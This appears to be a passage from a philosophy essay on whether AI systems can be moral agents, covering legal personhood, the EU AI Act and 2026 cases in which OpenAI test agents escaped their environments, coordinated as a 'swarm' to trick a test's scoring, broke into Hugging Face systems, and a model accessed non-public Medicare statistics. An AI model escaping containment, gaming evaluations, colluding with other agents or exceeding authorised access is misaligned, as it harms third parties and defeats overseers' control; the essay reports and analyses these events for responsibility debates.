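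Legal personhood is different from moral agency. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, including some ships. A newborn baby is also a legal person but not a moral agent. A state could therefore consistently grant legal personhood to a ship and deny it to a machine that was a moral agent.

*HB 1746*, a bill in the Missouri House, would also try to settle a question of fact by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law. A legislature can tell courts how to treat a machine, but its vote is not evidence about whether the machine feels anything. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical, and objects that they close the question permanently. A later legislature could repeal them, but it would need a reason to revisit the question.

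### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on people and organisations according to what they do with an AI system, and none on the system itself. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Deployers use it in their work. Importers and distributors also have duties. Under the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

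The Act thus spreads responsibility across a network, as distributed accounts recommend, but only among the people and organisations in it. This is close to Brey's view that machines affect moral outcomes without being agents. The Act also assigns duties before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to decide after an accident whether the machine could be responsible.

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, thinks regulators need more than this. He proposes rating systems by their complexity, autonomy and predictability, partly to identify cases in which designers have in effect delegated moral agency to the machine. In his view, a machine that enforces a norm without further human intervention exercises part of its designers' authority, which justifies speaking of moral agency even if the machine understands nothing. But one of his examples is a cash machine that refuses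 to pay out more than the customer's balance, and nobody would think the machine deserved blame if it wrongly refused. Regulators might well be able to use the three ratings to identify systems that need closer supervision, but a machine can be complex, autonomous and unpredictable without being able to act for a moral reason.

### Why institutions might spare a moral agent

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault, and institutions sometimes spare people who could deserve blame. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain between civil servants and the state, in which civil servants give up much of their discretion and follow the rules in return for little or no blame for decisions that comply with them. Civil servants remain moral agents under this bargain, so a public body's refusal to blame someone does not show that she lacks moral agency.

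There are also practical reasons not to hold machines liable. Liebman notes that a machine could not pay a court's judgment unless it had the right to own property. He also notes that legal personhood for AI could shield the people behind it from liability, as companies already shield their owners. A legislature could therefore believe that some machines are moral agents and still sensibly direct every legal claim to the humans and companies involved.

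Courts and legislatures would thus probably treat machines much as they do now whether or not any machine was a moral agent, so their conduct gives an individualist little evidence either way. On the simple version of the social account, a community that withholds blame from machines keeps them from being moral agents. The conduct of courts and legislatures matters more on that account, but they are only part of the community.

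### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, agents in the tests escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' conduct at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents in separate environments exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason given in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

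OpenAI answered for the Hugging Face incident, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions and that the incident should never have occurred. It also admitted that one of its teams had seen early signs in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company isolated the model mainly involved, delayed some training and tightened its safeguards.

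Greenblatt states that the agreement with OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own inquiry. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes from the company, not from independent investigators.

### Single agents and the swarm

According to OpenAI, some agents read the messages, wrote that the activity was clearly unethical, and declined to take part. Another recognised that its next action was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when a different agent told it to.

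On an individualist account, whether any of these agents was responsible depends on what moral agency requires. Véliz holds that none could be responsible unless it could feel. Someone who requires only responsiveness to reasons can count the refusals as evidence of moral agency, since the agents named a moral consideration and acted on it. The agent that paused is a weaker candidate, because it dropped its objection when another agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. But people also give in to their peers this way, and we usually blame them for it.

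It is also unclear which individual is responsible, because individualist accounts usually rely on human bodies to tell agents apart, and these agents had none. One internal model accounted for about 95% of the activity, so most of the agents were separate runs of the same system. If each run is an individual, it may no longer exist by the time anyone asks it to explain itself. If the model is the individual, then it probably both refused to take part and took part hundreds of times.

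The arguments from design have a less obvious result here than for a tightly controlled machine. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating, and it suspects that this made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. Nobody at the company had intended this, so the agents were not carrying out a designer's secret plan. Gudmunsen's condition could still excuse them if the training was the causal source of what they did, because the condition also covers unintended results of other people's actions.

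The agents as a group are another candidate. They divided up work, traded help and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". Some waited when another asked them to, but others ignored such requests, and the agents had no settled way to make decisions that bound them all. By Erskine's criteria, they were closer to a temporary coalition than to a state or a company. An individualist who accepts group agents could therefore reasonably deny that these agents formed one.

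A distributed account does not require the group to be an agent. By default, Floridi's rule would assign responsibility to the 700 agents and the people who set up the tests, but not to the agents that declined. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse here than at the chemical plant, because these agents could read one another's messages. Under the rule, those responsible should also help correct the outcome, and it was OpenAI's staff who corrected it. Hanson would assign responsibility to the agents, staff and equipment together, which leaves open who among them should have acted differently.

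### The company and its staff

For anyone who accepts that companies can be moral agents, OpenAI is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it chose which safeguards to use in the tests. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, the company had monitoring in July and did not run it on these tests.

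Knowledge was scattered among the staff, much as it was among the engineers at the plant. The team that saw the signs in May and the leaders who responded in July each knew part of what had happened. But a company has managers and reporting lines to bring such information together, so it is fair to blame OpenAI for failing to do so, while it would not be fair to blame twenty strangers for the same failure.

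An individualist who denies that companies are moral agents has to look for responsibility among the staff. People who saw the early signs and did not pass them on, or who approved tests without monitoring, may be responsible if they could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI's summary does not identify them, and the outside investigators did not examine their conduct, so there is too little public evidence to say whom to blame or how much.

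For a social account, the relevant evidence is how people responded. They expected an explanation from OpenAI. OpenAI took what Strawson called the objective attitude towards the agents, isolating the model and planning better training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents. But METR wants to know how training and deployment produced them, which is closer to finding a fault than to hearing a defence.

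There were a few exceptions. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is the kind of thing people say to excuse someone. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". Two comments do not amount to a practice, so on the simple version of the social account OpenAI was responsible and the agents were not, though this could change if such responses became common.

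The careful version of the question is whether it would have been fitting to hold the agents to account. The agents did something like this among themselves. One proposed contacting an outsider, raised an ethical worry about the proposal and invited objections, and another told it not to go ahead. This suggests that at least some of them could process and reply to a moral demand. But a reply that affects one exchange is a small part of answering for oneself. Nobody has shown that an agent confronted with the attack would later act in keeping with an apology, or even that the same individual would still exist in the next run.

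### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of its agents' activity found further incidents. On 18 June, an unreleased model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The company said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had accessed no personal health records.

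OpenAI apologised publicly in late September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that his opening statement acknowledged that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Kwon apologised for actions he said nobody had directed, whereas Air Canada had treated its chatbot as a reason why the airline should not pay.

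Kwon's apology covered both the model's access to the portal and OpenAI's handling of the disclosure. People decided how and when to tell the Australian government, so there is no responsibility gap for the delay, whatever one thinks about the model. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had wanted to contact technical staff on the Australian side, which he called a mistake. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

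Kwon called the breach itself accidental. If an employee had gone into the portal on his own initiative to find answers, his employer could have called this unauthorised, but not an accident. The word fits only if the model's own aims are ignored and all that matters is whether a person meant the breach to happen. Kwon's description therefore presupposes a no-go view, so the company's apology provides no independent support for it.

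The committee nevertheless had good reason to question Kwon rather than the model. Only the company could explain the delay and promise to report future breaches sooner. The Australian government is still considering whether the breach was illegal, and if it concludes that it was, only the company could face any penalty. These reasons would hold even if the model were a moral agent.
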